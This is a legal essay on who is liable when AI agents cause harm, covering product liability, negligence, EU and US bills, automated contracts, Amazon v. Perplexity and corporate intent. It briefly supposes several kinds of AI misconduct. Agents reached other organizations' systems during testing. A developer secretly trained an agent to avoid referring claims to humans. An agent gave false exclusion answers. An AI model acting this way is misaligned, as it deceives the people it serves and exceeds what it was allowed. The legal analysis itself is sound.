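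The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to split up the claim, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. A hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

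### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred the argument Air Canada seemed to be making, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, enacted as Assembly Bill 316, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the text.

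The section does not make deployers automatically liable. The policyholder would still have to prove every part of her claim, including carelessness, and the insurer could still use several arguments:

- **Reasonable care.** The insurer tested the agent and monitored its answers.
- **Causation.** The policyholder would have missed the deadline anyway, or the city would have won the case.
- **Foreseeability.** The insurer could not have expected this kind of mistake.
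- **Other people's fault.** The policyholder ignored a letter from the city that stated the deadline, or the developer had just installed a faulty model.

Suppose a jury assigns 25% of the fault to the policyholder, 45% to the developer and 30% to the insurer. Her damages fall to $30,000. California makes defendants jointly liable for financial losses, so she can collect the full $30,000 from the insurer. The insurer can then try to recover $18,000 from the developer, unless it gave up that right in their contract.

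The foreseeability defense could let deployers make the banned argument in another form, because "nobody could have predicted this answer" is close to "the AI did it on its own". Whether the defense succeeds depends largely on how precisely a court describes the harm. The insurer could not have predicted this particular sentence about this deadline, but it could have predicted that a language model would sometimes give wrong answers about deadlines. Yao discusses scholars who favor the broader description. That description would prevent most deployers from using the defense for ordinary mistakes, though it would not settle how to divide the blame between deployer and developer.

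Connecticut's rule is narrower. Since October 2026, it has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### What courts have not decided

No US appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a company is vicariously liable for an AI agent's mistake as if an employee had made it. If the policyholder sued today, her lawyer would probably claim negligence and add vicarious liability as an alternative. The insurer would argue that agency law treats programs as instruments. A trial judge could accept that argument and still let the negligence claim continue, so the vicarious liability question may take years to reach a higher court.

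It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to show that it was careful. A court might accept a test on 1,000 old questions, or it might require the insurer to keep the agent away from legal deadlines. Industry standards usually help settle such questions, but few exist yet for agents that deal with the public.

The effect of a warning is also uncertain. The insurer could print "Answers may be wrong. Please check important deadlines" under the chat window and argue that the policyholder was not justified in relying on the agent. She could reply that the insurer had replaced the people she used to ask with the agent. The *Moffatt* tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, but it might have taken a different view if there had been a prominent warning. The insurer's argument would be weaker if it also advertised the agent as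 an expert on claims.

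## When the developer pays for the agent's harm

The policyholder who missed the city's deadline could also sue the developer. Product liability is the obvious claim, because parts of it do not require her to prove that anyone was careless. She would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused her loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. Her claim would probably fail on the last point, because she lost only money.

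Suppose the same storm floods another customer's basement. He asks the agent whether he can switch the power back on, and it says yes. He gets an electric shock that costs him $40,000 in medical bills and lost wages. Both customers relied on a wrong answer and lost the same amount, but the injured customer has a much better chance under product liability law.

### Whether an AI agent is a product

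Judges developed product liability for physical goods, so the developer would argue that a subscription to a hosted agent is a service, for which it owes only reasonable care.

US courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* collects the main rulings. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media, a federal judge in California treated some features of the platforms as products. A California state judge in similar cases held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue.

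*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) produced the first major ruling on a chatbot built on a language model. A mother sued after her teenage son's suicide, and a federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product and refused to dismiss her claim. The claim rested on defects in the app's design, not on the ideas it expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

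The distinction between design and content is a problem for both of the insurer's customers, because they are complaining about what the agent told them. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to an encyclopedia of mushrooms after readers picked and ate poisonous ones, partly out of concern for free speech. The developer would compare the agent's answer to a sentence in that book. The customers would do better to attack a design choice, such as letting the agent answer legal and safety questions without looking anything up.

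### Three kinds of defect

A wrong answer does not prove that the agent was defective. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that every AI agent makes some mistakes and that the law does not demand perfection. US law recognizes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing.** The item departs from its intended design, like a car with a cracked brake line. The maker must pay even if it took all possible care.
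- **Design.** The maker built the item as planned, but the plan was unsafe.
- **Warnings.** The maker did not give reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable risk.

Courts have two tests for a defective design, and some use both. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Nobody knows what an ordinary consumer expects of an AI agent, and the developer can lower those expectations by publicizing the agent's error rate. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. This test closely resembles negligence, so product liability is less strict than it is reputed to be.

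Under the cost-benefit test, a developer can be liable even when the deployer was careful enough. In the earlier example, a single insurer could reasonably accept an expected loss of $4,000 a year from wrong answers about deadlines. If the developer sells the same agent to 100 such insurers, the expected harm is $400,000 a year. If the developer could make the agent check an official database of deadlines for $150,000 a year, a design without that check looks unreasonable.

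The rules on proof vary by state. Under the standard California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the customer has to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the developer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would spare the customer part of the expensive investigation that a negligence claim requires. Many other states require the customer to identify a safer design.

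A warning can protect the developer even if the injured person never saw it. Herbosch explains that a maker of medical products may have to warn only the doctor, because it has no practical way to reach the patient. A developer that told the insurer in writing not to use the agent for legal or electrical advice has a similar argument. The insurer's decision to ignore the warning would be good evidence of its own negligence.

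### Proving that the defect caused the harm

The customer must also show that the defect, and not some other feature of the agent, caused the wrong answer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this requirement will defeat many negligence claims against AI developers. Even if a developer did too little testing, nobody can look inside the model and establish that more testing would have prevented a particular answer. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable.

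Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed this requirement when it would have shut out a whole group of deserving claimants. For example, when a maker fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

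An expert could also test the software in a way that is impossible with a human employee, by putting the man's question 1,000 times to the original agent and 1,000 times to a version that looks up safety advice. If the original gives the dangerous answer 300 times and the other version gives it three times, the design probably caused the accident. The expert can do this only if the developer has kept the old model and the insurer has kept its settings.

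### Why a purely financial loss may not count

Under the American Law Institute's summary of US product liability law, a seller is liable for "harm to persons or property caused by the defect". The man's medical bills and lost wages count because they result from an injury to his body. If the agent's advice had started a fire, the damage to his house would count too.

The woman's house was also damaged, but by a tree rather than by the agent. The agent caused her to lose a legal claim against the city. That loss is purely financial, and most courts would not let her recover it through product liability. They worry that one mistake could cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, and they reason that businesses can divide financial risks by contract. The insurer could have done that with the developer, but the policyholder had no opportunity to.

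Under this rule, the insurer in the earlier example would have to rely on its contract with the developer, because the $1.8 million it overpaid was a financial loss.

The policyholder could sue the developer for negligence instead, but courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases too. An exception is negligent misrepresentation, which generally protects people whom the defendant intended to guide with the information, or knew its customer would guide with it. The policyholder could argue that this covers her because the developer built the agent to answer policyholders' questions. The developer would reply that the information came from the insurer, which chose the agent's tasks. Her claim against the insurer is simpler because she was dealing with the insurer.

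### Flawed training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch offers injured people a way to avoid the cost-benefit test. Suppose the developer meant to train the agent on current electrical safety guides, but one batch of documents was full of errors. Herbosch suggests that a court could treat the bad data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable however careful it had been.

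The argument depends on what counts as the product. On a broad view, the product includes the training process, so the choice of data is part of the design. On a narrow view, it is only the finished parameters, the numbers the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Bad training data is then more like bad steel in a car, which is a manufacturing defect. Herbosch thinks the right view depends on the facts, such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

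Herbosch acknowledges that there is no established case law for this and that models also make mistakes for other reasons. Two further difficulties remain. A typical manufacturing defect makes one item worse than the others, while bad data affects every copy of the model, as a bad design would. A manufacturing defect must also depart from the intended design, but a developer that knowingly trained its model on unchecked text from the internet got the data it planned to use.

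The theory therefore works best when the developer wrote down a standard for its data and the data failed to meet it. An injured person would need the developer's internal records to prove that. Congress could make the argument easier by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill on product liability for AI, because its wording describes training much better. The bill replaces "manufacturing" with "development or process used to produce", according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

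### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, a professor at Yale Law School, thinks ordinary negligence should be the main basis for suing companies that develop large AI models. Product liability covers only products that someone has sold or commercially distributed. It would not apply to harm caused by a model that thieves stole because the developer had stored it carelessly, or by a model the developer was using internally. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim because the developer never sold the model, but he can sue for negligence.

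Product liability also focuses a jury on the finished product, while many of a developer's mistakes happen in testing and monitoring. A model's behavior comes from training, which finds the parameters by trial and error, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Asking a jury about "an alternative design" can therefore be confusing when the complaint is that nobody tested the model properly. If the developer ignored reports from ten other insurers that the agent was giving dangerous electrical advice, a negligence claim describes the problem more directly.

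A third objection concerns people harmed by a product they did not buy. In 1998, a federal appeals court rejected a bombing victim's claim against the maker of the fertilizer used in the bomb. The victim could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. The insurer's customers have a milder version of this problem, because the insurer bought the agent and knew more about its limits than they did.

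Ramakrishnan also rejects vicarious liability as a substitute for negligence, for reasons that apply especially to developers:

- An agent sent to buy party supplies might defraud somebody in an unrelated conversation. That is hard to describe as part of its job.
- A person might download an open-weight model and run it at home. The developer no longer controls the model, so it is not working for the developer.
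- A model might repeat an error from a database that its developer supplied. If it was reasonable for the model to trust the database, the model was not "negligent", and the developer would escape vicarious liability for its own bad data.

The objections about theft, internal use and downloaded models are convincing, but they hardly apply to an agent that a developer sells to an insurer and still hosts. In many states, the man with the flooded basement could claim under both product liability and negligence, and his lawyer would probably plead both.

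Ramakrishnan wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. First, developers should sometimes have to pay for financial or emotional harm if the model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. That would help a customer whom the agent defrauded, but probably not the policyholder, who was harmed by an ordinary mistake. Second, a malfunction should be enough to get a case to a jury, without other evidence of carelessness, if it resembles a crime or an intentional wrong or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Telling a man to restore power in a flooded basement might qualify.

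Neither change would fix a problem that Ramakrishnan finds in liability law generally. A developer that investigates its model's risks creates documents that injured people can use against it, which gives developers an incentive not to investigate. Strict liability would not remove this incentive, because proof that the company knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government also needs to regulate developers before harm occurs.

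### Shadow principals

An AI agent can appear to work for one company while its developer, another company, shapes much of what it does. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents and describes their influence as persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with them because it focuses on the person the agent is supposed to be acting for.

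If the insurer pays the developer $50 for each claim the agent completes, the developer earns more when the agent finishes a claim than when it passes the claim to a person. The developer could train the agent to answer difficult questions rather than refer them, and the insurer might never find out. A human handler who secretly took instructions from an outside company with its own financial interest would breach the duty of loyalty, but the agent owes no such duty, and the developer can say it only supplied software.

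Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it. One adaptation could hold each company responsible for the instructions it gave. The insurer would be responsible for assigning the agent to storm claims, and the developer for training it to avoid referrals. A court would need both the developer's training instructions and the insurer's settings, which are much harder for a policyholder to obtain than a conversation transcript.

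### The new EU rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, even if customers use them over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An agent already on sale by then remains under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new product.

An injured person still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. The developer remains responsible for later updates under its control and cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

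The directive would help the man with the flooded basement but not the policyholder who missed the deadline. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or harm to businesses.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Its courts would keep applying the older national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

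The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, potentially including claims for financial losses where national law allows them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Some members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, have since said that recent incidents with AI agents revealed gaps in the law, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

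In some of the incidents that worry these politicians, agents reached other organizations' systems while developers were testing the agents. The new Product Liability Directive would give the victims little help, because a model at that stage is not yet on the market and many of the victims are businesses. The AI Act allows regulators to fine a developer, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

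### US bills and the employer's model

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But few precedents establish who pays when an agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

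Several bills would settle part of that question. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A New Jersey bill would do the same for chatbots and make their providers strictly liable, as the headline of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* indicates. Another Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

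Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The bill would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

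| Law or proposal | What makes the developer liable | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product | Product liability |
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product | Product liability |
| Trump America AI Act | Failing to take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Negligence |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | An employer's liability |
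| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended action by a model against an outsider | An employer's liability |

The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act draft most resemble employer liability, because liability under them depends on what the agent did and not only on how the company built it. But they hold the developer liable, while respondeat superior would hold the insurer liable. Treating the developer as the employer makes sense for mistakes that come from training, but less sense if the insurer told the agent to answer questions the developer never intended it to answer.

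The SAFE AI Act draft could also go further than employment law, because an agent's unintended actions may have nothing to do with its job. Liability for such actions would avoid the gap in Ramakrishnan's party-supplies example.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would cover both the companies that operate agents and those that develop them. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, a standard closer to negligence than to an employer's liability.

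### Dividing the loss

The developer and the deployer will often both be at fault. Suppose a jury finds the developer 60% responsible for the man's electric shock because it trained the agent badly, and the insurer 40% responsible because it ignored a complaint. Of the $40,000 in damages, the developer's share is $24,000 and the insurer's is $16,000.

If the developer is bankrupt, the insurer pays the whole $40,000 where defendants are jointly liable, as in the earlier California example. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the man would get $16,000 from the insurer and lose the rest.

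A company can usually claim a contribution only from someone who was also liable to the injured person. When the loss is purely financial, the law may protect the developer from the policyholder's claim over the missed deadline. If it does, it will generally protect the developer from the insurer's claim for contribution too. Whether the insurer could recover the $18,000 in the earlier example would then depend on its contract.

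Contracts can also reverse a jury's division. If the insurer promised to cover all claims arising from its use of the agent, it would have to reimburse the developer's $24,000. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a model state law that would void such promises when they shift the liability of a "frontier" developer, one that builds the most advanced models. Under the draft, courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. The insurer's developer might not qualify as a frontier developer if it rents its model from a larger company, in which case the insurer's promise could remain valid.

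The AI LEAD Act would protect deployers differently. A deployer could be liable for misusing an AI system or modifying it without permission, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is almost the opposite of an employer's liability. It would save the insurer legal costs but give the insurer less reason to supervise the agent.

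### What liability insurance leaves out

An insurer and its developer each need their own liability insurance. A general liability policy typically covers bodily injury and property damage, such as the man's electric shock. Errors and omissions insurance covers financial losses from professional mistakes, such as the missed deadline. A cyber policy usually covers a leak of customers' data.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover errors and omissions or protect company directors. It excludes claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so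 two companies with the same agent can have very different cover.

The risk is difficult to price because an agent can respond differently to the same request and may leave few records of why it acted. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, written for actuaries, describes an agent that works for a claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Li has little doubt that the law would treat the agent as a tool and attribute the offer to its owner. It is harder for an actuary to estimate how often such a mistake will happen and how much it will cost. One faulty update could also cause the same mistake at hundreds of companies in a week, while human handlers' errors are mostly independent.

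The insurer in the example should read the exclusions in the developer's policy as well as its own. The developer's promise to cover the agent's mistakes is worth only what the developer can pay from its own money if its errors and omissions policy excludes AI.

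## Contracts and offences that depend on intention

A policyholder can win most of the claims described so far without proving that anyone meant to harm her. But a contract requires people to agree, and most crimes require a guilty mind, such as knowledge that a statement is false. The law does not treat an AI agent as having intentions. Lawmakers dealt with this decades ago for contracts by treating the software's actions as those of the person using it. That solution works badly for crimes, because it establishes who acted but not whether anyone had a guilty mind.

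### How software can make a contract

Courts decide whether someone agreed to a contract by considering what a reasonable person would have understood from their words and conduct. If an insurer sends a letter offering $8,000 to settle a claim and the policyholder accepts, the insurer is bound even if it can prove that the employee who signed the letter was thinking of another claim. This test can also apply to software, which can produce words that a reasonable person would take as an offer.

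Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters, writing in 1999, assumed that a program could only follow preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might change this and expected courts to adapt the act if it did.

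The federal E-SIGN Act is less definite. Baker McKenzie points out that it leaves courts room to decide when to attribute a program's action to the person it would bind.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. The other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

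### A settlement for $90,000

Suppose the insurer lets its agent settle claims for up to $10,000. The agent emails a policyholder an offer of $90,000 for storm damage, and she accepts. One of the ten remaining handlers later works out that the claim was worth $60,000.

If a human handler with the same limit had sent the email, a court would look at the handler's authority. Actual authority comes from what the employer told the handler, and here it is limited to $10,000. Apparent authority comes from what an outsider reasonably believes because of the employer's own words or conduct. The insurer put the handler in charge of the claim and never told the policyholder about a limit, so she could reasonably believe that the handler had power to settle it. The insurer would probably owe her the $90,000.

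If an agent has neither kind of authority, the employer can refuse the deal. The outsider can then usually sue a human agent for wrongly claiming to have authority, but nobody can sue an AI agent.

If the law treats the software as a tool, the question of authority does not arise. The insurer used the software to make settlement offers, so the offer is the insurer's own. The $10,000 limit is an instruction the insurer gave its own equipment, and the policyholder has no reason to know about it. The insurer owes $90,000, which is $30,000 more than the claim was worth.

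Its best remaining argument is mistake. US courts can cancel a contract if one party made a serious mistake and the other had reason to know of it. In 2023, a man got a California car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He did not try to enforce the deal, and a court would very likely have refused to enforce it.

| What the policyholder could see | Offer from a human employee | Offer from an AI agent treated as a tool |
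|---|---|---|
| She claimed $95,000 and knew of no limit | The insurer probably owes $90,000 | The insurer owes $90,000 |
| She claimed only $9,000 | The insurer can refuse, because her belief in the handler's authority was unreasonable | The insurer can probably cancel for mistake |
| The insurer had told her in writing that a manager must sign any offer above $10,000 | The insurer can refuse | The insurer can probably refuse, because she could not reasonably take the email as a final offer |
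| The sender's only job was to book inspections | The insurer can probably refuse | Uncertain, because the email may show nothing but the insurer's name |

The two treatments mostly give the same result, because both protect an outsider only if her belief was reasonable. They can differ in the last row. A policyholder knows that a booking clerk doesn't settle claims, but she may have no way to tell a booking program from a claims program. The insurer could argue under the UNCITRAL text that it did not use the program "for that purpose", and a court would have to decide whether that matters when the policyholder could not have known.

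An insurer that wants its limit to bind policyholders therefore has to tell them about it, for example in a line at the foot of every message. A block on amounts above $10,000 has to apply to outgoing offers, because by the time a payment is blocked, the insurer has already made the contract.

### When both sides use software

The rules on mistake are harder to apply if the policyholder has an AI agent too. Suppose she claims $9,000, the insurer's agent offers $90,000, and her agent accepts within a second. No human on her side had the chance to notice that something was wrong.

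Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a similar case in 2020. Because of a fault at an exchange called Quoine, a program run by the electronic trading firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were void for mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and expected, mainly when he wrote the program. He had not foreseen that other traders would be making such a mistake, so the majority rejected the argument and held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

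The majority used the programmer's thinking in place of the program's because B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input. That doesn't work well for an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote down how it should respond to an offer of $90,000. Mance's approach fits better. A reasonable person who saw an offer ten times the size of the claim would suspect a mistake, so the policyholder could not keep the money just because she had left the reading to software.

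### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

AI agents now log in to many websites with a customer's password. The leading case on whether an agent may access whatever its user may access concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent that can shop on Amazon for its user.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. Perplexity did not make the agent identify itself to websites, a step that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its California equivalent. In March 2026, a trial court temporarily barred the agent after finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

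On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit canceled that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), describing the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the court had to decide who was using the tool to enter Amazon's computers, and it decided that the customer was. Comet runs on the customer's computer, and only that computer communicates with Amazon's. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, which the court did not consider enough to count as entry.

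The judges also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a shopper who asked the agent to buy batteries might be guilty of helping. They did not believe Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

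The court decided who had entered Amazon's computers. It did not decide whether Amazon could refuse entry, so the ruling does not establish that an agent may go wherever its user may. Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service and enforce those terms against its customers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the decision concerns agents that run on a shopper's own machine. The judges left open how they would treat an AI company that had more control over its agent, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

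Those limits matter to the insurer because the developer hosts its agent. Suppose the agent uses the insurer's password to check prices on a roofing supplier's website, which bans automated visitors. The developer's computers would connect directly to the supplier's, whereas Perplexity's computers never connected directly to Amazon's. The supplier could therefore argue that the developer was the one accessing its computers. In 2016, the same appeals court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA because it kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The insurer can avoid the problem by getting written permission from the supplier.

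### How a company gets a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so US courts also apply respondeat superior to crimes. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* explains that the doctrine defines a company's mental states in terms of its employees' mental states. In 1909, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates. Since then, a company has generally been guilty of a federal crime if an employee committed it in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

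Suppose a claims handler who wants to close claims faster tells 300 policyholders that their policies exclude water damage, knowing that this is false. The handler has committed fraud, and so has the insurer, even if its managers forbade such lies.

Suppose the AI agent gives the same false answer to 300 policyholders, and no employee knows. The policyholders still lose as much money, and the insurer still saves as much. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, and because the insurer has replaced its handlers with the agent, there is no employee whose intention a prosecutor could attribute to the company.

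Existing law narrows this gap. A manager who sets up the agent to mislead people has the necessary intention and is using the agent as a tool. A manager who strongly suspects that the answers are false and deliberately avoids checking can count as knowing, under the doctrine of willful blindness. Courts have sometimes also combined what several employees knew separately. The gap remains where nobody at the company knew or suspected anything, or where nobody left evidence of it. An email in which a manager mentions complaints about water damage could decide the case. A company that never reads its agent's logs is less likely to create such an email, which gives companies a bad incentive to leave the logs unread.

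Some regulatory penalties avoid the gap. California's insurance code penalizes an insurer that misrepresents its policies knowingly, or so often that it amounts to a general business practice. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per act, or $10,000 if the act was willful. If the state counted each of the 300 false answers separately, the insurer could face penalties of up to $3 million if a human handler had lied, and up to $1.5 million if the agent had given the answers. The insurer could argue that 300 answers among 24,000 claims are too few to be a general business practice. The state could respond that the 300 should be compared only with claims for water damage, most of which the agent may have got wrong.

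Requiring organizations to prevent fraud doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Since September 2025, a large organization in the UK commits a crime if an employee or other "associated person" commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the organization's leaders knew about the fraud, but does have to show that someone committed it, and an AI agent can't commit fraud because it is not a person.

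### The extended corporate mind

Diamantis, whose proposal to treat algorithms as employees was discussed earlier, had already tried to fill this gap in another way. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) argues that the law must sometimes treat a corporation as if it knows the information on its servers and intends the decisions its automated systems reach. Calling the agent an employee would not be enough by itself, because a court would find no guilty mind in it.

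The idea comes from the "extended mind thesis" in philosophy, which holds that a person's mind includes anything outside the brain that helps enough with thinking, such as a calculator or a file of addresses. On this view, someone who looks up a friend's address in a notebook knows it in much the same way as someone who remembers it. Diamantis applies the thesis to companies, which now do much of their thinking with algorithms.

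Suppose 40 policyholders have complained about the false answers on water damage, and the complaints are in the insurer's database, but no employee has read them. Under present law, a court would have difficulty finding that the insurer knew about the false answers. On Diamantis's view, the court could make that finding if the database was part of how the insurer made its decisions. The insurer would then no longer benefit from leaving the complaints unread.

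If a company is treated as knowing everything in the millions of documents it may store, almost any failure becomes a knowing one. A court could limit the rule to information that the company's systems actually use. The insurer would then know about the complaints if its agent searches the complaints database before answering a policyholder, but it would not know what is in a backup that no system opens. Under this test, the insurer would benefit from keeping its agent away from the complaints, though that decision would be some evidence of willful blindness.

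If the law treats the agent's decisions as the company's intentions, an insurer with a faulty agent could also be convicted of fraud when it was careless or only unlucky. That would put it in the same category as a company whose managers planned the deception, although the law normally saves its harshest punishments for people who meant to do wrong.

### Objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, would rely less on anyone's state of mind. Their 2024 essay describes AI programs as risky agents without intentions and, in Li's summary, therefore places responsibility on the people or companies in the position of principal. Ayres and Balkin worry that rules based on intention could make it legally safer to use software than to employ a person.

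One proposal is to use objective standards, which depend on what happened and what was foreseeable. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also disregard intention and apply a duty of reasonable care or strict liability. Either way, the standard would apply in practice to the people who design, deploy and use the AI system.

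Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The rule is meant to let people discuss public affairs without fear of being sued over an honest mistake. A program has no such fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection. They compare a program that defames someone to a badly designed product rather than to a reckless journalist.

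This is convincing for civil claims, because the insurer's policyholders mainly want their money and can get it under a rule about reasonable care. It is less satisfactory for crimes. If a court presumed that the insurer intended to deceive people, the insurer could be convicted of fraud for a mistake. If the court dropped intention, the insurer would no longer face a fraud charge, and carelessness usually carries a lighter punishment.

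Judges are also reluctant to make such changes. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which US courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A court that follows this rule is unlikely to read "intentionally" as "foreseeably", so legislators would have to make the change.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, reply that courts have never been able to look inside a mind. They infer intention from conduct, and they already attribute it to companies. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, an article from the law firm Jones Walker, describe the five factors that Gervais and Nay would use to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

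- how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal in spite of obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard it is to explain or reconstruct what it did;
- where it was working, including whether it dealt with vulnerable people.

The court would then attribute the intention to a person or company, and the AI system would not need to become a legal person.

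The second factor is the most useful for judging the false answers about water damage. An expert could ask the agent the same question about cheap and expensive claims. If it wrongly cites an exclusion in 2% of the cheap claims and 30% of the expensive ones, the false answers look like a way to save money. If the rate is the same for both, they look like ordinary errors.

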